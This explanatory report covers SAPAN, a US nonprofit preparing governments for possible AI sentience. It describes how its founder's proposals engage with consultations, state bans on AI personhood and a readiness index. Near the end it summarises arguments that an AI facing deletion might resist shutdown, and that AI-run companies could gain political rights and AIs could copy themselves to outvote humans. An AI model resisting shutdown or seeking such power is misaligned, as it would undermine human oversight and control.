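# SAPAN's submissions to government consultations on AI policy

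## What SAPAN is and how governments take comments on AI

SAPAN, the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network, is a small American nonprofit that wants governments to prepare for the possibility that some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can suffer. Its founder, Tony Rost, has divided it into two organisations under the name The Harder Problem. Such a group can put its ideas to officials by drafting model legislation, a ready-made bill that lawmakers can adopt or adapt, or by submitting comments when an agency or international body asks for them. Officials' obligations to commenters depend on the kind of call, and in most of the recent calls on AI they had very few.

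### Origin and aims

Rost is the main source on SAPAN's beginnings. In an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to do good, he says he spent two decades as a technology executive and served a term advising the State of Oregon on technology and workforce policy. When AI began to advance quickly, he assumed that lawyers and advocates were already drafting frameworks for the harder questions. He looked and "found almost nothing", and the prevailing view was that such work was premature. He says he started SAPAN in late 2023.

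Rost calls SAPAN's field policy readiness for AI welfare. He lists its work as benchmarking governments, drafting model legislation and building coordination in a field that "barely exists yet". The work began with the Artificial Welfare Index, which scores 30 governments on recognition, governance and legal frameworks for AI sentience. Replying to a reader of the same post, Rost distinguished SAPAN, which keeps to policy and law, from Eleos AI, an organisation that does original research on AI welfare. SAPAN argues that governments do better to prepare a framework before the question of AI sentience becomes urgent than to improvise one under pressure. It does not claim that current systems are sentient.

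### Sentience, AI welfare and the case for preparing early

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is narrower than consciousness, which covers subjective experience of any kind. A system that experienced colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, takes this distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Birch and reserves "sentience" for questions of governance, because the capacity to suffer grounds a claim to moral consideration. AI welfare is how well or badly things go for an AI system itself, if it has interests. The term came into wider use with *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by philosophers and AI researchers. It urged AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for relevant features and prepare policies,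 whereas SAPAN addresses governments.

The argument for early preparation starts from scientific disagreement about AI consciousness. Rost cites an assessment by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who compared current AI architectures with six theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate among existing systems but thought future ones might qualify. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that existing language agents may meet the conditions of one of those theories, which holds that consciousness arises when specialised processes share information through a common workspace. Experts therefore disagree about current systems as well as future ones, and Rost does not expect them to agree soon.

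He then raises the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can shape it easily but do not know what rules it needs. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. Rost concludes that governments should build the capacity to respond now, while preparation is cheap. To show what is at stake, he cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a global moratorium until 2050 on creating artificial experience, but he does not endorse it.

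However, if officials cannot yet know what governance is needed, a framework they write today may be the wrong one. This is a much stronger objection to detailed protections than to, say, a standing committee that can weigh new evidence. Rost's historical argument is also open to question. In the forum post he names infants, animals and entire human populations, and observes that in each case the mistake was to underestimate who could suffer. But later generations recognised all of these as failures of that kind, and a list put together this way could hardly include the opposite error of overestimating who can suffer. That error can also do harm, and Rost concedes in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) that companies could use claims about AI's moral status to resist regulation or shift liability.

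Rost's own writing is less clear about how much these probabilities should matter. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems will have subjective experience by 2034 was 25 to 30 per cent. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, he treats such figures as far from negligible, given the moral stakes. In the Regulatory Review article, he writes of the same survey: "These are not numbers that demand precautionary governance." The two remarks are consistent only if readiness means less than protection, such as having officials who know how to assess a claim of sentience but no legal safeguards for machines yet.

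### From SAPAN to The Harder Problem

Rost explained what became of SAPAN in *Prebunking AI Consciousness Before the Frames Harden*, a grant application on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors. He writes that he founded the organisation in January 2024, "originally as SAPAN", slightly later than the date in his forum post. He and his colleagues later split education and advocacy into two organisations with separate strategy, finances and operations. The Harder Problem Project, which applied for the grant, kept the educational work: guides for journalists, clinicians and teachers, and the Sentience Readiness Index, which covers 31 jurisdictions. The Harder Problem Action Fund took over advocacy. The Fund describes its work in *A Governance Window for AI Welfare in the EU AI Act* as tracking legislation, lobbying and mobilising action on specific opportunities.

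The Project continues SAPAN under a new name and with a narrower purpose, while the Fund has taken over SAPAN's work of making requests to governments. Rost does not date the split, but he was publishing under the new name by 2026. *The Sentience Readiness Index* is the Project's paper, and the post on the EU AI Act is the Fund's. Rost signed the Regulatory Review article as executive director of "The Harder Problem", which could mean either organization. None of the three is a SAPAN document, although they are good evidence of how its founder's thinking developed.

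SAPAN is small. Rost reports that he has worked unpaid since its founding, alongside a full career at a technology services firm, and that its money comes from a modest number of small donors. He asked Manifund's donors for $48,600 to cover six months, including pay for himself at 15 hours a week. SAPAN has a 12-member Science Advisory Board, which includes the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who has argued that people should recognise a duty of moral consideration towards AI systems by 2030. Written comments suit an organisation of this size because they require neither a lobbyist nor an invitation.

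### What happens to a comment in the United States

Most of the recent federal calls for comment on AI were requests for information (RFIs), in which a US agency asks for views without proposing a rule. The agency publishes the request in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared there on 6 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump ordered the plan. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, ran the consultation for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Officials listed suitable topics ranging from chips to export controls. They did not list sentience or AI welfare, but they invited responses on "any relevant AI policy topic", so a comment on either would have been acceptable.

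The commenter then writes to the agency's specifications. For the Action Plan, each institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, under its own name. The response had to include a statement that the government might reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution". The government could therefore adopt an idea from a comment without crediting its author, so a missing credit is weak evidence that the idea went unused. A similarity between a comment and a later policy does not prove that the policy drew on that comment either, because many commenters may have made the same suggestion.

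Comments go into a docket, the numbered public file in which an agency collects comments on one matter. Under the notice for a later call on AI research (Federal Register, 2025), commenters were to use docket NSF-2025-OGC-0001 on Regulations.gov, the government's comment website, and could not edit or remove a comment after submitting it. The record of a filing is the best proof that an organisation took part. For example, the entry for *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance* (Williams, 2025), an advocacy group's response on the Action Plan, includes the date of receipt (14 March 2025, a day before the deadline), a tracking number, the docket, the organisation's name and the attached document.

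The deadline is usually 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the stated date. Officials then review the comments and publish them, though they may redact or withhold some. For the Action Plan, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* is a public archive of 10,068 responses. Staff removed duplicates, off-topic submissions and confidential material before publishing it, and NITRD added a disclaimer that the responses do not represent the government's views. A comment's appearance on a government website therefore shows that someone submitted it and that staff judged it responsive, not that anyone agreed with it.

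An agency has almost no obligations to a commenter after publication. In the Action Plan notice, officials promised to take comments "into consideration". The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that "OSTP will not respond to individual submissions." The office added that no response would oblige it to pursue the ideas submitted.

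When an agency proposes a rule, meaning a regulation with the force of law, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to publish notice of the proposal, let the public comment, consider the comments and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said agencies must consider and respond to significant comments. These are, roughly, comments that would cast doubt on the rule if they were correct. The agency may answer many of them together and may reject them all, but a court can set the rule aside if the agency ignores an important objection. An RFI contains no proposed rule, so a commenter whose argument goes unanswered has no comparable ground for a lawsuit.

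### Written input to the United Nations

A United Nations consultation is even further from rulemaking. The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a General Assembly resolution, created an international scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other parties. Diplomats Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. The United Nations invited governments, academics, companies, technical experts and civil society groups to send written views on the Dialogue's themes and structure. It accepted submissions through a portal until 30 April 2026, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute that reports on UN negotiations.

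Respondents answered set questions. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), published for a group promoting public participation, shows what they were. Respondents were asked what would make the first Dialogue a success. They were also asked to choose up to four priorities from the General Assembly's list of themes and, two questions later, to say whether the list had missed any issue. AI welfare was not a listed theme, though the "ethical" implications of AI might include it, so an advocate of AI welfare could raise it most directly in answer to the question about missing issues.

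A US agency collects comments for its own document or decision, whereas the UN collected submissions for a discussion among states, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The outcome was a summary by the two chairs, not a rule or a set of replies to contributors. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* describes the summary as covering the main discussions and emerging areas of convergence. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the organisers with asking participants how the forum itself should work, and report that civil society groups sent more submissions than any other group. They also find it unclear how much the suggestions will influence what happens, and note that the UN lacks the authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments. The United States, whose companies matter most to any policy on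 AI welfare, took little or no part in the Dialogue.

### The main rounds of 2025 and 2026

Governments held four large consultations on AI during the lifetime of SAPAN and its successors. SAPAN could have commented on each, but an open call is not evidence that it did.

| Round | Closing date | Responses | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan RFI | 15 March 2025 | 10,068 | NITRD |
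| AI research and development plan RFI | 29 May 2025 | 350 | Federal Register |
| Regulatory reform RFI | 27 October 2025 | 793 | Federal Register |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 30 April 2026 | 1,532 | United Nations |

The counts are not strictly comparable. The figure of 350 for the research plan is the number of comments at Regulations.gov. NITRD's archive for that round, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, holds 333, without duplicates and off-topic submissions. The 793 responses on regulatory reform, in the Federal Register (2025), are also a count from Regulations.gov. The United Nations counted unique written submissions for the Dialogue.

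The rounds also differed in how well they suited a group concerned with AI sentience. The Action Plan call had the broadest scope and drew by far the most responses. In the research plan call, officials asked which areas the federal government should fund over the next three to five years, especially work that industry was unlikely to do. A case for public research on AI consciousness would have fit that question. The recommended length for responses was two pages, and the maximum was ten. Officials also said they would consider the Action Plan responses when writing the research plan, so a single filing in March could be considered for both plans.

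The call on regulatory reform left the least room for comments on AI welfare. OSTP asked which federal statutes, rules and policies hinder the development and use of AI, and all six of its questions concerned such barriers and ways to remove them. It acknowledged that the benefits of AI could not come through "complete de-regulation", and it noted that existing law assigns responsibility to human actors. An advocate of new institutions for AI welfare could have started from either remark, but OSTP had not asked about such institutions.

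## What SAPAN has asked governments to do

Web searches for SAPAN's full name and for Rost's name found no comment by SAPAN to a government or international body, and no text of any bill it drafted. The searches did not check every file in the Action Plan responses (90 FR 9088), the research plan docket (NSF-2025-OGC-0001), the regulatory reform docket (OSTP-TECH-2025-0067), the AI dockets of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or consultations by the UN, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They also did not cover SAPAN's own website. SAPAN may therefore have filed a comment that the searches missed. The most specific requests on record are Rost's own. In June 2026, under the new name, he proposed an expiry date and a review mechanism for state laws that rule out AI consciousness or personhood.

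### Traces of filings and model bills

Rost said on the Effective Altruism Forum that SAPAN drafts model legislation, but he gave no title, summary or sponsor for any bill. Without those details, readers cannot tell how SAPAN would define sentience in law, who would have which duties, how a state would enforce them, or whether any lawmaker took up a draft. In his Manifund application, Rost listed what the organisation had built since 2024, including a media guide, discussion guides for teachers and resource pages for professionals, but no comments to governments or bills. This is weak evidence that SAPAN produced none, because the application was for the educational half of the old SAPAN and Rost sent readers interested in advocacy to the Action Fund.

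SAPAN had an obvious opportunity to testify on Ohio's House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient. The witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) cover three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and include neither SAPAN nor Rost. The only witness listed as an opponent came from TechNet, a technology industry group. SAPAN could still have written to legislators privately.

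Drafting any bill would set SAPAN apart from most specialists. Almost all the experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* opposed legislation on the subject for now, while a few had mixed views and one supported legislation of some kind. How much SAPAN disagrees with them depends on what its drafts contain, since a bill creating an advisory committee would commit a state to much less than a bill giving AI systems rights.

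The Harder Problem Action Fund, SAPAN's advocacy successor, has published a plan for future submissions called "Sentient 112". The name refers to Article 112 of the EU AI Act, which requires a review of the law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Fund wants to build a coalition for joint submissions, approach members of the EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI before they settle their priorities, and commission welfare criteria that the European Commission could measure. It also points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains the phrase "risk to non-human welfare", which nobody has defined in practical terms. Asking officials to define that phrase is a smaller request than asking for a new law. When the Fund described the campaign, it was still inviting criticism and looking for collaborators, and it had not yet drafted a submission.

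Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford have made a similar request in a public document. In an interim report, the UN's advisory body on AI had proposed that AI "should be governed inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". Saad (2024), in *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, objected that readers could take "all" to exclude those who cannot take part in governing, such as infants, future people, some animals and possible future AI systems. He proposed removing "by", so that the principle would read "governed inclusively and for the benefit of all". He drafted a sentence extending the benefits to "all moral stakeholders who may be unable to participate in the governance process", including future AI systems whose capacities give them moral standing. He also asked for evaluations of advanced systems for markers of consciousness and sentience, and for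 a dedicated study of AI systems with moral standing. Jeff Sebo, the SAPAN adviser, helped with the text, but he signed it for his programme at New York University, and it is not a SAPAN filing. The advisory body's final report of September 2024 kept "by and for the benefit of all".

### An expiry date and a review trigger

In The Regulatory Review, Rost objects that none of the state laws and bills denying AI consciousness or personhood has an expiry date or a mechanism for scientific review, and that none distinguishes present AI systems from later ones. He proposes a sunset clause that would end each law after ten years unless the legislature reauthorised it. "At a minimum", he writes, legislators could include a review trigger. The legislature would have to review the prohibition if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published an assessment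 finding that scientific understanding of AI cognitive states had materially changed.

Rost offers no statutory wording for the trigger. A drafter would have to settle who decides that a change is material, how long the review lasts and whether the ban stays in force meanwhile. Rost mentions a hard case. In April 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported emotion-like representations inside its model that drive the model's behaviour, but they cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Panels could disagree about whether that is a material change. Sponsors, often federal agencies, also commission most of the National Academies' reports. Unlike a sunset clause, which takes effect on a set date, the trigger might never operate if nobody paid for an assessment.

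### Oklahoma's bill with the two provisions

Rost uses Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, by Representative Cody Maynard, to show how a sunset clause would work. According to *HB3546* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would have prohibited granting personhood to AI systems, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects from 1 November 2026. Companies, municipalities and other organisations that were already legal persons would have kept that status. The House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. Rost reports the vote but does not mention that the bill died on 14 May, after it had reached the Senate and before his article appeared.

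If the ten years ran from the effective date, the provisions would have worked as follows.

| Event | Bill as written | With a sunset clause | With a review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect, 1 November 2026 | AI personhood prohibited | AI personhood prohibited | AI personhood prohibited |
| National Academies report a material change | No effect | No effect | Legislature must review the ban |
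| Ten years pass, 1 November 2036 | Ban continues | Ban ends unless legislators renew it | Ban continues unless legislators change it |

If the ban on AI personhood expired, Oklahoma law would again have no express rule, and anyone who wanted personhood for a machine would still have to persuade a court or the legislature to grant it. Opponents of AI personhood would therefore lose less than the word "sunset" suggests. The bill's breadth is a bigger practical problem. If the clause applied to the whole act, the bans on personhood for animals and for environmental elements such as rivers would also expire, although new findings about AI are irrelevant to them. Rost does not say whether his clause would cover those bans, but a drafter could limit it to AI.

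The review trigger fits Oklahoma's bill less well than Ohio's, in which legislators would declare a scientific conclusion. Rost calls the Oklahoma bill an "AI consciousness bill", but BillTrack50's summary mentions only personhood, and companies and municipalities already have legal personhood, which doesn't depend on consciousness. A scientific assessment would matter to legislators who think that legal status should depend on mental capacity, but Maynard's stated reasons are different. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' press release *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he said that rights come from the Creator and that machines must never have the status of the people they serve.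 Someone who holds that view could accept every finding in a National Academies report and still vote to keep the ban.

### Rost's reasons

Rost's main argument in The Regulatory Review is that laws denying AI consciousness would contain no means of correcting a mistake. Legislators would enact the same wording whether they were right or wrong. He does not object to legal definitions of death or intoxication, because scientists broadly agree about those.

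To show that the question is open, Rost cites the 25 to 30 per cent estimate from the survey of 582 AI researchers. In his paper on the readiness index, however, he gives it as the combined result for those researchers and 838 members of the US public, so it is not a purely expert estimate. Respondents estimated the chance of sentient AI by 2034, whereas Oklahoma's ten-year ban would have run until late 2036. If AI systems had become sentient by 2034, the sunset clause would have left the ban in place for about two years or more afterwards. Of the two provisions, only the review trigger, though vague, could have obliged legislators to reconsider the ban sooner.

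Rost also fears that these laws would discourage research without restricting it. He cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but Rost says funding for it fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years. He concedes that the mechanism differs, because the state bills do not restrict research funding.

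The difference is larger than that concession suggests. Congress aimed the amendment at the agency that funded the research, and it also moved $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had been spending on gun research, to other work. CDC officials had good reason to think their budget was at risk, whereas a state ban on AI personhood threatens nobody's grant. The history also weakens Rost's case because the amendment is part of an annual spending law. Congress had to renew it every year, and did, so frequent expiry did not bring the funding back. Funding returned in 2020, with the amendment still in force, after Congress had clarified that the CDC could study gun violence and then voted money for it. If the danger is that officials will read too much into a law, a sentence in the law stating that it does not discourage research would address that danger more directly than an expiry date ten years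 away.

Rost's British example is more promising. Under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, a standing committee examines how government policy affects sentient animals. Rost writes that the United Kingdom did this "rather than legislating which species qualify", which is inaccurate, because the Act specifies that it covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. Still, a minister can add other invertebrates by regulation in any year in response to new evidence, and the committee can draw attention to that evidence. An American state could set up a similar committee to follow the science between legislative debates, without giving an official power to lift the ban.

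### Liability

Maynard's practical worry was that companies would blame their software for harm. He said in the press release that the bill would prevent people from using AI to "avoid accountability", and in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI". Kalantry, a critic of such bills interviewed for the same article, gave the example of a self-driving car. If the car were legally a person, its manufacturer might argue that an injured pedestrian should sue the car, which owns nothing.

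Rost is right that a sunset clause is compatible with this concern. For ten years the ban would apply in full. After that, expiry alone would give the manufacturer no defence, because the car would still not be a person and the pedestrian could still sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. The company would be better off only if a court or legislature later recognised the car as a person and let the car take over the company's liability. A careful drafter would add that the old rule still covers accidents from before the expiry date.

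But the ban protects injured people only indirectly, and a clause that leaves this protection intact does not improve it. BillTrack50's summary of the Oklahoma bill includes no rule about who pays when an AI system causes harm. Meeker (2025) reports in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, an analysis for the Ohio legislature, that Ohio's House Bill 469 also places requirements on developers, manufacturers and owners of AI systems. Legislators could make such requirements permanent and attach the expiry date only to the clauses on consciousness and personhood. Companies would then remain accountable whatever the legislature later decided about the status of machines.

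Other critics would drop the ban entirely. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* recommends clarifying liability for AI harms directly and keeping options open on personhood, and AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also considers such bans premature. Rost shares much of their reasoning but asks for less. His provisions suit a legislature that will pass a ban anyway, and a sponsor like Maynard could accept them without dropping it.

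### Sunset or repeal

Legislators can already repeal these laws in any session, since one legislature cannot bind the next. Rost therefore overstates his case when he writes that every such law "closes the question of AI personhood permanently". A sunset clause would still make a difference, because a ban's supporters would have to pass a bill to keep it, whereas now its opponents have to pass one to repeal it. Passing a bill means finding a sponsor and getting it through committees and both chambers, and then past the governor.

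House Bill 3546 suggests that this burden is heavy. The bill had overwhelming support in the House, and on 21 April it reached the Senate's list of measures awaiting a floor vote. BillTrack50 records no further action before the bill died three weeks later. A bill to lift a ban on AI personhood would start with far less support, so a permanent ban could easily outlast the beliefs that produced it. A sunset clause would at least force legislators to decide whether to renew the ban.

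An expiry date could also end a ban that most legislators still wanted, because a renewal bill can run out of time, as House Bill 3546 did. Rost's own models, the expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, illustrate the risk. Congress repeatedly extended several surveillance powers, then let three of them lapse in March 2020 when its members could not agree on terms. A review trigger would avoid that outcome if drafters kept the ban in force during the review, but legislators could then hold the review and take no action, leaving the ban unchanged.

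## What governments did with the question of AI sentience

Governments have done little to prepare for sentient AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has no section on the subject, and the American legislators who have taken it up have mostly tried to settle the question by law. Idaho and Utah prohibit legal personhood for AI systems, and bills in Ohio and Missouri would declare AI nonsentient. According to Rost's article in The Regulatory Review, none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review.

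### The documents that followed the consultations

The Action Plan has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. None of its headings concerns AI sentience, consciousness or welfare. Its closest commitment is to research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The White House justified this research by saying that the government cannot easily rely on unpredictable systems in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. Anyone trying to find out whether a system can suffer would also need such methods.

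SAPAN could not take credit for this commitment even if it had asked for interpretability research, because AI companies and safety researchers wanted the same thing. The plan has no provision on AI welfare, but officials could still have read a comment about it and decided that the subject did not belong in a plan for winning a technological race.

It is still unclear whether the federal research and development plan or the co-chairs' summary of the UN Dialogue mentions AI sentience. The Dialogue's opening speeches give a partial indication of its concerns. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, Secretary-General António Guterres names four priorities: safety, human rights, help for developing countries and disclosure of AI's environmental impact. All four concern AI's effects on people and their surroundings. Guterres closed by hoping for "AI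 by humanity, with humanity, and for all humanity", which is narrower than the phrase "by and for the benefit of all", to which Saad had already objected. The summary could still mention AI sentience if participants raised it later.

In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Rost finds no provision on the moral status of AI in the EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The OECD and UNESCO adopted their documents before SAPAN existed.

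### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho was the first state to rule out personhood for AI. Representative Tammy Nichols introduced the proposal as House Bill 647, according to Liebman's law review article *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). It became House Bill 720 and passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5 (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022). The full text, available in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), is two sentences long. Under the first, environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The second preserves the status of companies, municipalities and other existing legal persons.

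Utah's 2024 statute restricts officials more directly. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on a list of 11 categories, including AI, land, weather and plants. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals' legal rights, has challenged the law on separation-of-powers grounds. The case was pending when Rost wrote about it in June 2026.

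Rost counts North Dakota as a third state with such a law, but Liebman shows that legislators there changed the bill before passing it in 2023. The original text would have denied personhood "or any right personhood entails" to AI, animals and corporations. The final version only defines "person" for interpreting the state's statutes, so Liebman counts two bans. In *The Rights Monster*, a paper against AI personhood, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four. Other states may have passed bans during 2026, or the two papers may cover different kinds of law.

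| State | Effect on AI systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Prohibits personhood | In force since 1 July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" in state statutes, with no ban on granting personhood | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood | Enacted in 2024, under challenge in June 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would have prohibited personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2, died on 14 May 2026 |
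| Ohio | Would deny "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings" | Unlikely to pass before the session ends in December 2026 |
| Missouri | Would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law | Pending in June 2026, according to Rost |
| South Carolina, Washington | Would prohibit personhood, using Utah's list | Pending in June 2026, according to Rost |
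| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person | Announced in September 2026 |

Rost also lists a pending bill in Tennessee. But the regular sessions in Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington had ended before his article appeared, so any bill that had not passed would have to start again in 2027. Ohio's two-year session ends in December. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that legislators were unlikely to approve AI rules by then, in which case House Bill 469 would also lapse.

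Oklahoma's bill died, but probably not because legislators disliked it. Eger (2026) reports in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order* that most of the state's AI bills stalled in the same session. President Trump had issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI.

### The sponsors' reasons

Several sponsors were mainly worried about legal rights for animals and rivers. Nichols warned her colleagues in Idaho about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’*, an Associated Press report, describes her aim as preventing environmental protections that give nature some of a person's rights. In Washington, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a ban three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. He called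 the ban a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Rost concludes that most of these states never debated AI consciousness as a separate issue, so the bills are poor evidence of what legislators think about sentient machines.

Other sponsors did have AI in mind. When someone asked the sponsor of the Ohio bill how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. Maynard made a similar religious argument in Oklahoma, but he also said that people were confused about what AI systems are and that some were trying to marry their AI companions, according to a report carried by the Kiowa County Press. He filed the bill with two others, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). One would have required human review of some AI recommendations in state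 government, and the other would have kept companion chatbots away from minors. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

Liebman finds that supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws shared a conservative political and religious outlook and used apocryphal stories to create a moral panic. This explanation fits those two states better than it fits the later bills. Camuel is a Democrat, and BillTrack50 lists a Democrat among the nine sponsors of the Oklahoma bill. The worry that companies will blame their software also doesn't depend on religious belief.

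### Personhood, welfare protection and preparedness

A ban on personhood leaves more questions open than its sponsors' speeches suggest. Liebman describes two leading theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, so ships and corporations can qualify. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and liabilities, such as fundamental rights or liability for harm.

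Protecting a being's welfare does not require giving it all the rights of a person. Idaho law denies personhood to both AI and animals in the same sentence, yet the state punishes cruelty to animals. Its legislators could protect an AI system in a similar way without making it a person. North Dakota's original bill would have been a greater obstacle to such protection, because a court might have counted protection from cruelty among the rights that "personhood entails".

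States also do not consistently tie legal protection to the capacity for experience. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article comparing AI and embryos, points out that Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child "at any stage of its development". This includes stages before the embryo has a brain.

The Ohio and Missouri bills are more restrictive. They would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law, so a state court or agency would have no basis for treating one as capable of suffering, whatever the evidence. But universities could still study the question, and legislatures could still appoint committees to follow the science. Every measure in the table allows this kind of preparation, which is central to SAPAN's case.

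The most developed case against AI personhood comes from Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. They consider two routes to personhood. The first is natural personhood, which humans have because each is a lasting subject of good and bad experiences. Hoel and Aguirre argue that current AI systems probably have no experiences, and that any they did have would not belong to one lasting individual, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. The second is juristic personhood, which gives companies rights for practical reasons. This route is dangerous whether or not AI systems are conscious. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) adds that the agent would in effect acquire the company's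 rights, including the right to spend money on elections. AI systems could then argue for more rights, and if they ever won the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. Winning the vote is the least certain step, since companies have held property for centuries without being allowed to vote. But a machine-run company could do harm with the rights that companies already have.

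A month earlier, Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, had replied to a related fear, that AI rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. They argue that US law already balances one person's rights against other people's safety and requires a fair procedure for this. Even if a future AI system were a natural person with a right to continued existence, the law could require an off-switch that suspended it and stored its state. Reviewers would regularly decide whether it was safe to run again. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They also argue that a system with rights might accept suspension, whereas one that people could delete at will would have more reason to resist. They do not think current systems qualify as persons, and they do not recommend building ones that would. However, a suspension that reviewers kept extending would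 differ little from deletion, and an off-switch does not address the objection that AI systems could outvote people or control companies.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have minimal capacity to be conscious, partly so that people can deny AI personhood with a clear conscience. Engineers can build such networks only if they know which designs are likely to produce consciousness, so even firm opponents of AI personhood have a use for the research that AI welfare advocates want.

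### How Rost grades governments

SAPAN first compared governments in its Artificial Welfare Index. Rost's later Sentience Readiness Index is broader, covering 30 countries and the European Union as of December 2025 and including how prepared professions are and the quality of public debate. Each jurisdiction receives a score out of 100 in six categories, and its overall score is the weighted average of those six scores.

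| Category | Weight | What it measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | Whether law and regulation could accommodate claims about AI moral status | 38.2 |
| Institutional engagement | 15% | Work on AI sentience by government, researchers and civil society | 20.4 |
| Research environment | 15% | Academic capacity in consciousness science | 50.2 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | Preparation in health care, law, the media and technology | 16.5 |
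| Public discourse | 15% | Quality of public discussion of AI consciousness | 24.1 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | Ability of institutions to handle new problems | 49.9 |

Rost divided each category into indicators. Policy environment has four, worth up to 25 points each: the flexibility of legal definitions, the existence of a policy framework, the openness of regulation, and "foreclosure status", which presumably means whether the law has already closed the question. Large language models then scored each jurisdiction on these indicators in several runs. Members of the organisation's science advisory board and outside consultants helped review the results, and Rost revised scores that seemed wrong or unsupported.

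No government reached 60, the threshold for "moderately prepared". The United Kingdom came first with 49, which Rost attributes partly to its animal sentience law, followed by the European Union with 46.75 and the United States with 45.25. Turkey came last with 14.25, just below Russia. All 31 jurisdictions scored higher on research than on professional readiness. Rost gives the example of therapists, who have little guidance on how to respond when patients grieve because a company has shut down or altered an AI companion.

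The policy scores are harder to interpret. Mexico had the highest, 62, while the Netherlands and Turkey shared the lowest, 15. Rost attributes Mexico's lead to its AI governance bills and a proposed constitutional amendment to let its Congress regulate AI, but he mentions no provision on sentience in them. A country can apparently score well by being active on AI in general. The index rates countries as a whole and misses differences between states, so the United States' score of 35 is a poor measure of the effect of the bans in Idaho and Utah, although Rost considers such laws a serious mistake.

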